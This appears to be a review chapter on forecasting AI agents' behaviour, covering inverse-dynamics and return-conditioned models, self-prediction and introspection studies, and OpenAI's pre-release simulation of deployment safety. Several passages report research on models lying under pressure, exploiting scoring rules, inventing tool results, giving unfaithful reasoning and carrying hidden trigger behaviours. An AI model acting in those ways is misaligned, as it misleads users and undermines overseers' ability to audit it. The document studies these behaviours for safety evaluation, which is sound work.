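An inverse-dynamics model needs a later state, which a live forecaster doesn't have, but another model can predict one. Wu and colleagues used this approach when only 1% of their data included actions and another 95% contained only states. Adding the data without actions did not always help, but performance improved consistently when the network first predicted the coming states and then inferred the actions that would lead to them. Similarly, Wen and colleagues had a network fill in a robot's path to a chosen position and then infer the actions, which worked more reliably than predicting the action directly from the goal.

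In *When does predictive inverse dynamics outperform behavior cloning?*, Schäfer, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) analysed when this two-stage method, which they call a predictive inverse dynamics model, is better than direct prediction. Behaviour cloning, the direct alternative, trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action from the current state. Both are imitation methods, but the analysis concerns errors in predicting actions, so it also applies to forecasting.

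Their main quantity is the reduction in squared error from knowing the true future state:

Δ = average over current states of Var( E[ action | current state, future state ] ),

where the variance is over the possible future states. In the maze, let left count as 1 and right as 0. Without the exit, the best prediction is 0.5, with an average squared error of 0.25. With the exit, the error falls to 0.126, so Δ is 0.124. Schäfer and colleagues show that the two-stage method needs no more data than behaviour cloning, under some technical conditions and for large samples, as long as the extra error from predicting the state imperfectly is no larger than Δ.

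That condition is harder to meet than it may seem. Suppose the forecaster guesses the exit at random with the right probabilities, then treats the guess as true. The guess is unrelated to what the agent will do, and the average squared error rises to 0.374, which is worse than never considering the exit. Averaging over both exits brings the error back to 0.25. *When Does Predictive Inverse Dynamics Outperform Behavior Cloning?*, the later conference version, acknowledges this problem in its abstract, which states that the prediction adds variance as well as bias. The January abstract mentioned only bias.

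With unlimited data, then, predicting the future state can't improve a forecast based on the same inputs. It can help when data are scarce, because the state predictor can learn from records without actions and the inverse-dynamics model can learn from other tasks in the same environment. The method helps most where the same situation leads to different actions depending on where the agent is heading, and where its destination is fairly easy to predict. According to Microsoft's *Rethinking imitation learning with Predictive Inverse Dynamics Models*, it can do worse than behaviour cloning if the predicted states are too unreliable.

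Schäfer and colleagues tested the method on four navigation tasks, with up to 50 human demonstrations of each. Their simple state predictor found the most similar situation in the demonstrations and returned the state that had come next. To perform equally well, behaviour cloning needed about three times as many demonstrations on average, and up to five times as many. The predicted state affected the network's actions mainly near the goals, where people's actions varied most.

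They then replaced the human demonstrations with those of a planning program that always took the best action. The state predictor became more accurate, and the advantage over behaviour cloning grew. This is consistent with the claim that errors in the predicted state matter, but the rest of the explanation does not easily account for the larger advantage. If the program nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, Δ is close to zero, and there is almost no uncertainty for the future state to remove. Part of the gain probably comes from something else, such as the ease of following a recorded path.

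In a 3D video game, agents had to complete a 36-second course with 11 milestones. The two-stage method reached an average of 87% of the milestones after 15 demonstrations, while behaviour cloning needed 25 demonstrations to reach 81%. Schäfer and colleagues report this as 66% more data, but they tested only five training-set sizes, so the true ratio could be somewhat different. The state predictor in this test looked up the current time in one recorded demonstration, while the behaviour-cloning network, as the paper describes it, received only recent video frames. Some of the advantage may therefore come from knowing the time, which indicates how far along the course the agent should be.

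Both experiments measured task success, which an imitator can achieve by committing to either of two good routes, even if the person would have taken the other.

### Asking for an outcome

The Decision Transformer (2021) popularised the return-conditioned role in the table. It uses causal attention on sequences of returns-to-go, states and actions, and learns to predict each action. To use it as an agent, one enters a high return and takes the action it predicts. After each step, one lowers the requested return by the reward received. *RvS* (2021) places such models in a wider family that also includes models conditioned on a goal, such as a place the agent should reach.

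Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the prediction of a perfectly trained model as

P( action | state, return ) = P( action | state ) × P( return | state, action ) / P( return | state ).

The first factor is the agent's usual behaviour. The rest of the formula gives more weight to actions that often preceded the requested return. This is the same calculation as in the maze, with the return in place of the exit.

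Suppose an agent takes a gamble 10% of the time. The gamble returns 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the safe alternative always returns 1. Only the gamble can return 2, so when the model is given a return of 2, it predicts the gamble with certainty. That prediction is correct for the 2.5% of runs that returned 2, but it is a bad forecast of what the agent will do next, because the agent chooses the safe option 90% of the time.

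It is also bad advice, because the gamble pays 0.5 on average, half as much as the safe action. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, explain that the runs with a high return include some that were just lucky. Conditioning on a high return excludes the losing gambles, because those runs have a different return. More data doesn't help, since the model has already learned the conditional probability correctly.

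Paster and colleagues demonstrated this in a game with one safe action and two gambles, using data from an agent that chose at random. The Decision Transformer's best average return was −0.02, although the safe action always returned 1. In a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, it won at most about 60% of the time, and increasing the data from 250,000 to 5 million steps made no difference.

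These failures had gone largely unnoticed because most of the standard tests were nearly deterministic, including the simulated robots that both Wu and colleagues and Wen and colleagues used. If an action always has the same result, a run that earned a high return did so because of its actions. Paster and colleagues mention conversations and driving as more realistic cases where chance matters. Chance also affects coding agents, for example when a test passes on one attempt and fails on the next.

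Brandfonbrener and colleagues calculated how much chance the method can tolerate. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, the agent's average return falls short of the requested return by at most

ε × ( 1/α + 2 ) × H².

Here ε is the greatest chance, at any step, that the environment departs from its usual response, α is the share of logged runs that achieved the requested return, and H is the number of steps. With ten steps, ε of 0.1% and α of 5%, the bound on the shortfall is 2.2 out of a possible 10. The guarantee is weaker when the requested return is rarer in the log.

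Rare returns cause problems even when the environment is deterministic. Brandfonbrener and colleagues constructed an example in which the log almost never contains a return high enough to show which action is better. The number of runs needed to learn the better action grows as 10^(H/2), where H is the number of steps in a run, so 20 steps require about ten billion runs. Methods that learn the value of individual steps avoid this problem because they can combine good steps from different runs.

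### Repairing outcome conditioning

The easiest fix is to ask for a more modest outcome. In the gambling example, asking for a return of 1 produces the safe action. But sometimes no request works. In an example from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, with numbers added here for illustration, an agent takes a good action 10% of the time and a bad action otherwise. The good action succeeds 90% of the time and the bad one 10%, so each produces a success in 9% of all runs. Given "success", the model predicts each action with probability 50%. This is wrong as a forecast, because the agent takes the good action only 10% of the time, and also as advice, because the agent should always take it.

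Paster and colleagues prove that an agent can reliably achieve the outcomes it is asked for only if knowing the outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the environment's responses. A return of 2 fails this test, because learning of it raises the chance that the gamble paid off from 25% to 100%. Their method, ESPER, sorts runs into groups and replaces each run's return with its group's average return, which passes the test. One network learns to form groups that help to predict the agent's actions. A second network tries to predict the environment's responses from the groups, and training penalises the first network whenever the second succeeds.

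In the gambling example, all gambles, whether they won or lost, would ideally end up in one group with an average of 0.5, and all safe runs in another with an average of 1. Asking for the highest available value then gives the safe action. The table shows the best scores of three methods, where 1 is the highest possible average. Conservative Q-Learning estimates the value of each action instead of conditioning on a return.

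| Task | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-Learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four, against an imperfect opponent | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Connect Four result for the Decision Transformer is uncertain, because the text of the paper gives its limit as 0.2 rather than 0.8. ESPER did better in either case, but it needs a fairly good model of the environment, and training two networks against each other can be unstable.

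Leakage can also occur in ESPER, because the grouping network takes whole runs as input. If a group contains only winning gambles, the network that predicts the environment's responses will score very well, but only because the group label reveals the result. Paster and colleagues found that agents trained with such groups performed worse.

ESPER corrects the choice of action but not the forecast. Given the value 1, it predicts the safe action with certainty, while the agent in the log still gambles 10% of the time. A forecaster can either leave the outcome out or average over all possible outcomes. In the example, the agent gambles in all the runs that pay 2 (2.5% of runs) or nothing (7.5%), and takes the safe action in the 90% that pay 1. The average is a 10% chance of gambling, which matches the agent's actual rate.

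### An agent's own actions as false evidence

A related error can occur even when no one requests a particular outcome. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A sequence model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results but not what the expert knew.

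The model works perfectly as a forecaster of the expert. It gives each box a 50% chance of being opened. Once the expert opens one, the model predicts the prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is.

If the model has to choose a box itself, it picks one at random and adds the choice to its record. Because every choice in its training data came from the expert, the model again predicts the prize with certainty, although the true chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion.

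The solution is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which reveals nothing about the facts that the expert would have used. Let θ be the hidden location of the prize, a the action and o the result. After watching the expert, the correct update is

P( θ | a, o ) ∝ P( θ ) × P( a | θ ) × P( o | θ, a ).

After the model's own action, the middle factor has to go:

P( θ | do(a), o ) ∝ P( θ ) × P( o | θ, a ).

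The model can still learn from what it finds in the box. The error also disappears if the model's input shows where the prize is, because the expert's choice then adds no information. Ortega and colleagues note that observations in practice often reveal the task, which limits the error. They also show that training can teach a model the difference if the error signals are based on what the expert would have done in the model's place.

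Conditioning on a goal can cause the same delusion. Ortega and colleagues point out that the model treats a user's choice of goal as evidence about the hidden facts, even though it provides none. Similarly, when a user requests a return of 2, the model predicts as if the gamble were going to pay off.

This error can arise when someone runs an imitation of the target in a real environment to find out what the target would do. In the box problem, the imitation would find the frog half the time, while the expert never does. Someone who only forecasts another system's recorded behaviour avoids the error. So does a forecaster that simulates both the expert's choice and the contents of the box, because the simulated choice represents that of an expert who knows what the box contains.

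The target system may also make this error. A language model that learned from text by well-informed people may guess which file contains a bug, write the guess, and then continue as if it were known to be true. A forecaster with many traces of that model can learn to expect this, as it would any other habit.

Finally, a forecaster can go wrong when an operator changes what the agent does. Suppose that coding agents in a log succeed 80% of the time when they run the tests before submitting and 30% of the time when they don't. Part of the difference may arise because the agents that run tests had already found a promising fix. If a monitor forces an agent to run the tests, the command appears in the trace as usual, but it is no longer evidence of a promising fix, and a forecast of 80% would probably be too high. ("What a forecaster gains by influencing the outcome" covers forecasts that are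 conditional on an intervention.)

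## Forecasting a language model from its written reasoning, and asking it to forecast itself

Levy and colleagues point out that a reasoning model's written steps, though they look like ideal material for a forecaster, are often an unreliable explanation of its answer. Models leave out influences on their answers, such as a hint in the prompt, and altering the written steps often leaves the final answer unchanged.

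Levy and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict behaviour from any useful patterns in the text, whether or not the text accurately explains that behaviour. They compared this network with two frontier language models that read the same traces without this training. The target system might also be able to forecast its own behaviour, using information that never appears in the trace.

### Labels from ten reruns

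The trained network, which Levy and colleagues call a Behavior Forecaster, reads one trace (the question, the reasoning and the answer) and estimates one of two quantities. Rerun consistency is the probability that another run on the same question would give the same answer. Counterfactual sensitivity is how much the answer depends on one part of the question, measured by how much less often the model gives that answer when that part is missing.

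To make the labels, they ran the target ten times on each question. Suppose seven runs answer "true" and three answer "false". Each "true" run gets a consistency label of 67%, because six of the nine other runs agree with it, and each "false" run gets 22%. For counterfactual sensitivity, they also deleted one piece of evidence at a time and ran the target ten times on each shortened question. If c is the share of the original runs that gave the answer and c′ is the share after the deletion, the label is

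( c − c′ ) / c,

and negative values count as zero. An answer that drops from eight runs in ten to two in ten gives a sensitivity of 75%. They kept only questions where one answer appeared in at least 70% of the original runs, because otherwise ordinary randomness could look like an effect of the deletion.

This method needs no human annotators, but ten runs give only rough labels. If the true chance of a repeat is 50%, a label based on nine other runs will typically be off by about 17 percentage points, so even a perfect forecaster would not match the labels exactly.

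### Why the forecaster reads the question twice

The forecaster starts as a copy of the target, with a small extra network that turns the copy's activations into a forecast. The copy already has representations suited to this kind of reasoning text. Training then adjusts all of its weights.

To forecast rerun consistency, the extra network combines information from the whole trace into one number. Counterfactual sensitivity requires a number for each part of the question, which is harder because causal attention prevents the copy's activations at the question from using the reasoning and answer that follow. Levy and colleagues solved this by repeating the question at the end of the trace. The activations at each repeated word can use everything before it, and the forecaster averages its outputs over the words in each part. Using the full trace does not cause leakage because the observed run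 has already finished and the forecast is about other runs.

### Comparison with two strong readers

Levy and colleagues used three sets of questions: claims to check against evidence from Wikipedia (FEVEROUS), logic puzzles (RuleTaker) and mathematical word problems (TreeCut). Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, a model with public training data. They also tested Qwen3.5-2B, but not on the word problems, because its traces on those were too long. The table gives Spearman correlations, which measure how well the forecasts rank the cases, with 1 meaning a perfect ranking and 0 meaning no relation.

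| Forecast | Trained forecaster | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual sensitivity, OLMo | 0.731 | 0.690 | 0.672 |
| Counterfactual sensitivity, Qwen | 0.653 | 0.522 | 0.417 |
| Rerun consistency, Qwen | 0.740 | 0.267 | 0.224 |
| Rerun consistency, OLMo | 0.571 | 0.308 | 0.305 |
| – OLMo, fact-checking only | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.537 |
| – OLMo, logic puzzles only | 0.627 | 0.069 | 0.245 |
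| – OLMo, word problems only | 0.140 | −0.043 | 0.058 |

The trained forecaster did best overall on both tasks and both targets, using less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' estimated computation. Its lead over Opus was small for counterfactual sensitivity on OLMo, at 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.068).

For rerun consistency, the trained forecaster's lead depends heavily on the type of question. Opus scored slightly higher on fact-checking, but a difference this small means little with 75 test questions in each set. None of the forecasters did well on the word problems. The large gap is on the logic puzzles, though Opus did better there than its Spearman correlation suggests. Its Pearson correlation, which gives more weight to large differences, was 0.692. Opus probably identified the few clearly unstable answers but could not rank the many stable ones.

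A forecaster can also raise its overall scores by knowing which sets of questions tend to have stable answers, much as it can raise its pooled AUROC by knowing which coding tasks are hard. The trained forecaster could learn this from thousands of labelled traces, but Opus and GPT-5.4 had no labelled examples. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the benefit of knowing this target's habits from the benefit of knowing the base rates.

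### What the forecaster relies on

Levy and colleagues retrained the OLMo forecaster with parts of its input missing, with random starting weights, and with the copied weights frozen so that only the extra network could learn.

| Version of the forecaster | Counterfactual sensitivity | Rerun consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Question, reasoning, answer, question again | 0.723 | 0.554 |
| Question, answer, question again | 0.714 | – |
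| Question, reasoning, answer | 0.578 | 0.568 |
| Question, answer | – | 0.316 |
| Question only | 0.567 | 0.348 |
| Best input for the task, random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.477 |
| Best input for the task, copied weights frozen | 0.245 | 0.475 |

Removing the reasoning lowered rerun consistency from 0.568 to 0.316. The paper says it hurt both tasks "substantially", but counterfactual sensitivity fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, which is too little to interpret when each version was trained only once. Repeating the question mattered far more. Without the repetition, adding the reasoning and the answer barely improved on the question alone (0.578 against 0.567), as one would expect from causal attention.

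The reasoning text helps to predict whether an answer will recur, but there is little evidence that it helps to predict which parts of the question matter. A network given the question and the answer can often identify the facts the answer depends on. In a logic puzzle, deleting a rule used in the proof tends to change a correct answer, whichever model is solving it. The sensitivity forecasts may therefore reflect properties of the puzzles as much as properties of the target model. Testing the OLMo forecaster on another model's traces would help to show how much the forecasts depend on each.

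The version with random starting weights scored 0.477 on rerun consistency, well above both frontier readers. It is very unlikely to have learned to understand written reasoning from fewer than 20,000 traces, so it probably picked up simpler patterns, such as question type or trace length.

Levy and colleagues conclude that starting from the target's weights is necessary for strong performance. But they compare this with starting from random weights, which shows only that pretraining helps. Testing whether the target's own weights are needed would require starting from a different pretrained language model of similar quality.

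### New questions and hints

The forecaster depends on having seen similar questions. Levy and colleagues trained it on two of the three sets, then tested it on the third before and after fine-tuning it on that set for up to about 600 steps. The correlations were as follows.

| Unseen set | Sensitivity, before | Sensitivity, after | Consistency, before | Consistency, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
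| Fact-checking | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.242 | 0.539 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.005 | 0.438 |
| Word problems | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.118 | 0.193 |

On the logic puzzles, the consistency forecasts were useless before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning requires labels, and getting them means running the target ten times on each of more than a thousand new questions. For a company whose users keep asking new kinds of questions, a strong reader that needs no labels may be the better choice. Transfer to a more similar set of questions worked better, and a forecaster trained on other kinds of fact-checking beat both readers on numerical claims without further fine-tuning.

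In another test, the prompt suggested an answer, and the forecaster had to predict whether OLMo would have answered differently without the hint. A forecaster that had first learned counterfactual sensitivity had the highest Spearman correlation (0.800), followed by Opus (0.768), a forecaster trained directly on hints (0.732) and GPT-5.4 (0.668). By Pearson correlation, the directly trained forecaster beat Opus, 0.814 to 0.779. A strong model reading the written reasoning is therefore competitive on this task, even though Levy and colleagues chose the task partly because such reasoning often omits hints.

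### What would count as self-knowledge

Levy and colleagues also asked OLMo to read its own traces and forecast its own behaviour. It did much worse than the frontier readers, with correlations of at most 0.226 for sensitivity and 0.159 for consistency. After training, a copy of OLMo reached 0.731 and 0.571. The original may be too weak to do an unfamiliar forecasting task from instructions, so its poor results don't show that a model lacks useful information about itself.

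*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the privileged access hypothesis that a model can, with suitable prompting or training, draw on internal variables that outsiders can't reliably recover from its behaviour. A self-forecast supports this hypothesis only if it is more accurate than the forecast of an observer with the same information and similar ability.

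Comparing a model's reports about itself with another model's guesses can help show whether those reports come from introspection. After writing a sentence, a model can often tell whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, was high or low. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a different model, given the same prompt and sentence, guessed the temperature just as well, apparently because both were judging the style of the text.

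### Self-prediction and cross-prediction

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can forecast its own behaviour better than another model can. They asked models about their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as what the second character would be or whether the answer would favour wealth, and the models had to reply without any written reasoning. One model was trained on examples of its own behaviour (self-prediction), and a second model was trained on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour (cross-prediction). If the first model forecasts itself better on new kinds of prompts, it may be using information the examples don't contain.

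Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the stronger model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted itself correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of data doesn't seem to explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. Before this training, the models were roughly as accurate as always guessing the most common answer.

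Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its forecasts matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would not have shown this pattern.

One suggestion is that a model forecasts its own behaviour by simulating itself. If asked for the second character of the answer it would give, the model might begin to compute the answer internally and then extract that character. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that this would count as privileged access, since an outsider can't recover the simulated answer from the prompt.

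But self-simulation is of little use for forecasting. It can cover only what the model can compute before writing anything, and Binder and colleagues did not succeed with properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review or the length of a response. They acknowledge that one can learn the second character of an answer by running the model. The advantage of self-prediction over prediction by another model also disappeared on a more useful question, whether Llama would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?". Llama forecast this correctly in 74.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 76.5%.

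### Similarity as an alternative explanation

Models may predict themselves well simply because they are better at predicting models that resemble them. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Song and colleagues, who found no advantage for self-prediction beyond what similarity would produce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that models' judgements about grammar tracked their own sentence probabilities no better than they tracked those of other models. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* itself attributes the self-prediction advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions, but finds no evidence here that the model is explicitly aware of its own processing.

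Forecasters need to know whether a close relative of the target model, such as an earlier version, could predict the target as well as the target predicts itself. To test this, one could fine-tune a single base model into several versions that behave differently, then train each to forecast itself and all the others from equal numbers of examples. If each version forecast itself better than the others forecast it, similarity or general ability could hardly explain the result, because all the versions would have almost the same abilities and abstractions. Binder and colleagues came close to this test with their modified GPT-4o, but they compared its forecasts with its old behaviour, not with a sibling model's forecasts.

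### Reading the answer before the model writes it

An observer with access to a model's weights can forecast its behaviour from its activations, without asking it anything. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear probes, which make a prediction from a weighted sum of activations. The probes used activations from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the answer it would give after writing out an explanation.

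Each probe made a forecast only when its confidence was above a threshold. Ashok and May used separate validation data to set this threshold at the lowest level above which at least 90% of the probe's forecasts were correct. Below the threshold, the model wrote its answer as usual. On eight sets of multiple-choice questions, the probes made forecasts in 37% of cases on average.

Across 27 datasets, using confident forecasts in place of written answers cut computation by 65% on average, and task accuracy never fell by more than 1.4 percentage points. The accuracy figure makes the forecasts look better than they are, because it measures whether the final answer was right, not whether it matched the answer the model would have given. Ashok and May found that the model also tended to be wrong where the probes were wrong, so many forecasting errors did not lower task accuracy.

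The same method can give early warning of other behaviour. Probes predicting whether the model would refuse a request made confident forecasts for 83% of a set of malicious and harmless requests, and over 90% of those forecasts were correct. Probes could also predict some failures to produce a required format, though their accuracy on one such task was 84%, below the 90% target. When predicting whether the model would be unsure of its answer, they were confident in only around 4% of cases, and they failed to predict whether an answer would be correct. Longer outputs were somewhat harder to predict.

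These results show that the activations contain information about later behaviour, but an outsider may have the same information. For example, anyone who reads a malicious request can guess that a model will probably refuse it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* found that, in the tests of self-report it examined, a simple probe on the input embeddings, which represent the words before the network has processed them, did as well as the model itself. Doing well on those tests therefore did not require the model's own computation.

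In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether activations help a strong reader predict a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30. The forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, had to predict from a single transcript whether an edit like this would change the behaviour.

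Three tools that translate activations into words or labelled features did not improve Opus's forecasts over the transcript alone, and the same was true for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools usually identified both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever indicated that one caused the other. Access to a game-playing agent's plan helped much more, probably because a plan already lists the agent's likely moves. The activations may still contain useful information that today's tools miss.

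Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict how such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on prompts from a different source and on questions about hints. The researchers avoid calling this introspection, because training can teach a model how certain edits affect its behaviour without giving it access to its own workings.

### Do a model's explanations help an observer?

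A model can also help an observer predict it by explaining its answers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had them explain each answer. Other language models then predicted each model's answer for a case that differed from the original in at most two features, once with the explanation and once without it.

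The explanations raised the observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the target, which removed 11% to 37% of their errors. Explanations from other models that had given the same answer helped less, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues interpret this as evidence of privileged access.

The comparison shows that the explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but not that outside observers couldn't get this information from past behaviour. The observers saw only one of the target's past answers. With a few hundred, an observer might work out the target's criteria without any explanation, as the forecasters of bargaining agents did from past games.

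Explanations can also mislead. In 5% to 15% of cases, every observer predicted wrongly after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue straight and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve into the men.

### Asking a model how often it misbehaves

Operators often care more about a model's tendency across many situations than about a single answer. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether models can forecast their own tendencies. They used nine evaluations, covering behaviours such as lying under pressure, exploiting a badly designed scoring rule and giving up a correct answer when a user objects. Within each evaluation, they measured how often each model showed the behaviour under different conditions. For giving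 up correct answers, each condition was an academic subject. They correlated the measured rates with the models' forecasts.

Their twelve models include three frontier models, each tested with and without reasoning. The table compares self-forecasts with controls that use the same information.

| Information available | Forecast about itself | Control | Control's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | Same question about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
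| The model's measured behaviour elsewhere in the evaluation | 0.19 | Claude Sonnet 4 reads the same record | 0.28 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | Same question about AI agents in general | 0.28 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general. When the models had seen the exact questions, the average of other models' forecasts about themselves predicted a given model's behaviour better (a correlation of 0.35) than that model's own forecast did. Averaging removes noise, which favours the group in that comparison, but single models' answers also matched other models' behaviour almost as well as their own (0.25 against 0.27). The average of the other models' actual behaviour was the best predictor, at 0.53.

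Self-knowledge can help a model forecast its own behaviour only where models differ. On general knowledge, much the same subjects were hard for the different models, and Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a particular model. That share reached about 97% in tests of whether a customer-service agent breaks company policy. Even there, self-forecasts made with the test material in view had a correlation of just 0.11. However, the models were shown only the opening situation, not the long conversation that followed, and each correlation was calculated from just seven conditions.

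The self-forecasts were also biased. For harmful behaviour, models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general when they had only a description, and 9 points lower when they had the exact questions. An operator who must rely on a model's opinion would therefore do better to ask about AI agents in general. ("Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave" covers ways to estimate such rates from tests.)

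These findings are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute the start of a particular answer while processing the prompt, but that no single computation contains its rate of misbehaviour across many situations. Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge, though the confidence intervals do not rule out a small one. Some frontier models never misbehaved in certain tests, so there was no variation to forecast. The researchers also could not tell whether those models had recognised that they were being tested.

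### Reports of hidden behaviour

Ordinary questions may fail because the model has been trained to give standard answers about being helpful and harmless. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tried to overcome this by changing what happens inside the model while it answers. They worked with versions of Qwen3-14B that had learned a hidden behaviour, such as switching to French after a rare trigger word.

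The method, SAR, first compares the model's activations on its fine-tuning data with those on ordinary prompts. The average difference is a direction in activation space that represents the learned behaviour. SAR then trains a small set of extra weights that keeps the activations close to this direction while the model answers general questions about itself. A second constraint discourages the model from performing the behaviour, such as answering in French, instead of describing it.

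An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one set of extra weights on many models with known hidden behaviours and then applies it to new models. Kutsyk and Zieliński compared it with SAR on seven hidden behaviours and a control model without one. They asked 100 questions, sampled five answers to each, and counted a question as a success if at least one answer described the target behaviour. SAR succeeded on 66% of questions on average and Introspection Adapters on 39%. A distinctive behaviour other than the target appeared in 29% of SAR's answers and 59% of those from Introspection Adapters.

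One experiment gives some evidence that the reports depend on the model and not only on its training data. Kutsyk and Zieliński applied SAR at five points during the training of the French-switching model, using the same data each time. Before the model had properly learned the trigger, SAR succeeded on at most 8% of questions. Once the model responded reliably to the trigger, SAR succeeded on more than 50%. Someone who had only read the training data could not have known when that change would occur. But an observer who also ran the model with the trigger would have noticed it, so this is still not information available only to the model.

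Some models had also learned something broader than their training examples suggested. One was trained only on false answers to trivia questions but then gave false answers more generally. An automated judge classified 420 of SAR's 500 reports on this model as describing the general tendency. That count is probably too high, because independent raters who checked such classifications across the experiments agreed with only about 30% of them.

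SAR outputs a description of a behaviour, without a probability. An auditor who doesn't already know the target can't tell whether a report is true or invented by reading it. But if a report mentions French, the auditor can test for that behaviour repeatedly to find out whether it exists and how often it occurs under the tested conditions.

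## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

Before releasing a new model, a developer wants to know how often it will lie about its work or produce forbidden content once millions of people are using it. The new model has no log of real use for a forecaster to learn from yet, but its predecessor does, often a very large one.

The old log supplies realistic situations. It contains what people really ask, in the proportions in which they ask it, and test designers find both hard to invent. It can't show how the new model will affect its users, because every user message in it responds to the old model. If the new model is warmer and people begin to confide in it, the old conversations won't contain the situations that follow. ("Forecasts that change the behaviour they forecast" covers this feedback.)

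Developers often test new models on prompts chosen for their difficulty. The results help to compare models but are of little use for predicting how often a model will misbehave. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for an August update of that model, warns that error rates on such prompts don't represent ordinary traffic. In simulated conversations with difficult users, 90.1% of the updated model's responses about self-harm were acceptable, down from 96.7% for the previous model. Yet online tests of the updated model showed no increase in undesirable responses.

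### Replaying old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a more direct method at OpenAI, where they all work. It has five steps:

1. Sample user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep the prefix up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next response to each prefix.
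3. Run an automated audit of the responses to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, have another language model grade every response with a fixed prompt. The share of responses it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to the new model's real responses and compare.

The notation "5.4 → 5.2" means a simulation in which GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. Each simulation covers only one response. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

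Unlike a recorded user, a synthetic user can react to the new model. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents on customers played by a language model. Failure scores in simulation and in real use correlated strongly across four versions of one agent, but that is a very small sample, and two of the paper's authors work for the company that makes the simulator. Nubank also uses the simulations to choose which versions to try on real customers, which requires less accuracy than estimating exact rates.

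Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models (the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). They left out business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files, among others. They tracked 20 categories: 11 kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and 9 others that mostly involve dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a tool. For GPT-5.4, the observed rates ranged from about 2 to 322 per 100,000 responses. Both the forecast and observed rates count responses that a grader flagged. If the grader makes the same mistakes before and after release, a forecast can look accurate even though both rates are wrong.

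### Changes in direction and exact rates

The simplest forecast is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. When the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 84% of cases. This forecast compares a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors that affect both partly cancel.

For nine kinds of disallowed content, Williams and colleagues could also compare the simulation with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. There were only 13 large changes, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly (92%) and Challenging Prompts 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were on extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test, so it predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of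 the 10 large changes and Challenging Prompts on 7. Across all 27 changes, large and small, the simulation was right on 20 and Challenging Prompts on 16.

The forecasts of exact rates for GPT-5.4 ranged from impressive to very poor. The table shows six of the 20 categories, in flags per 100,000 responses.

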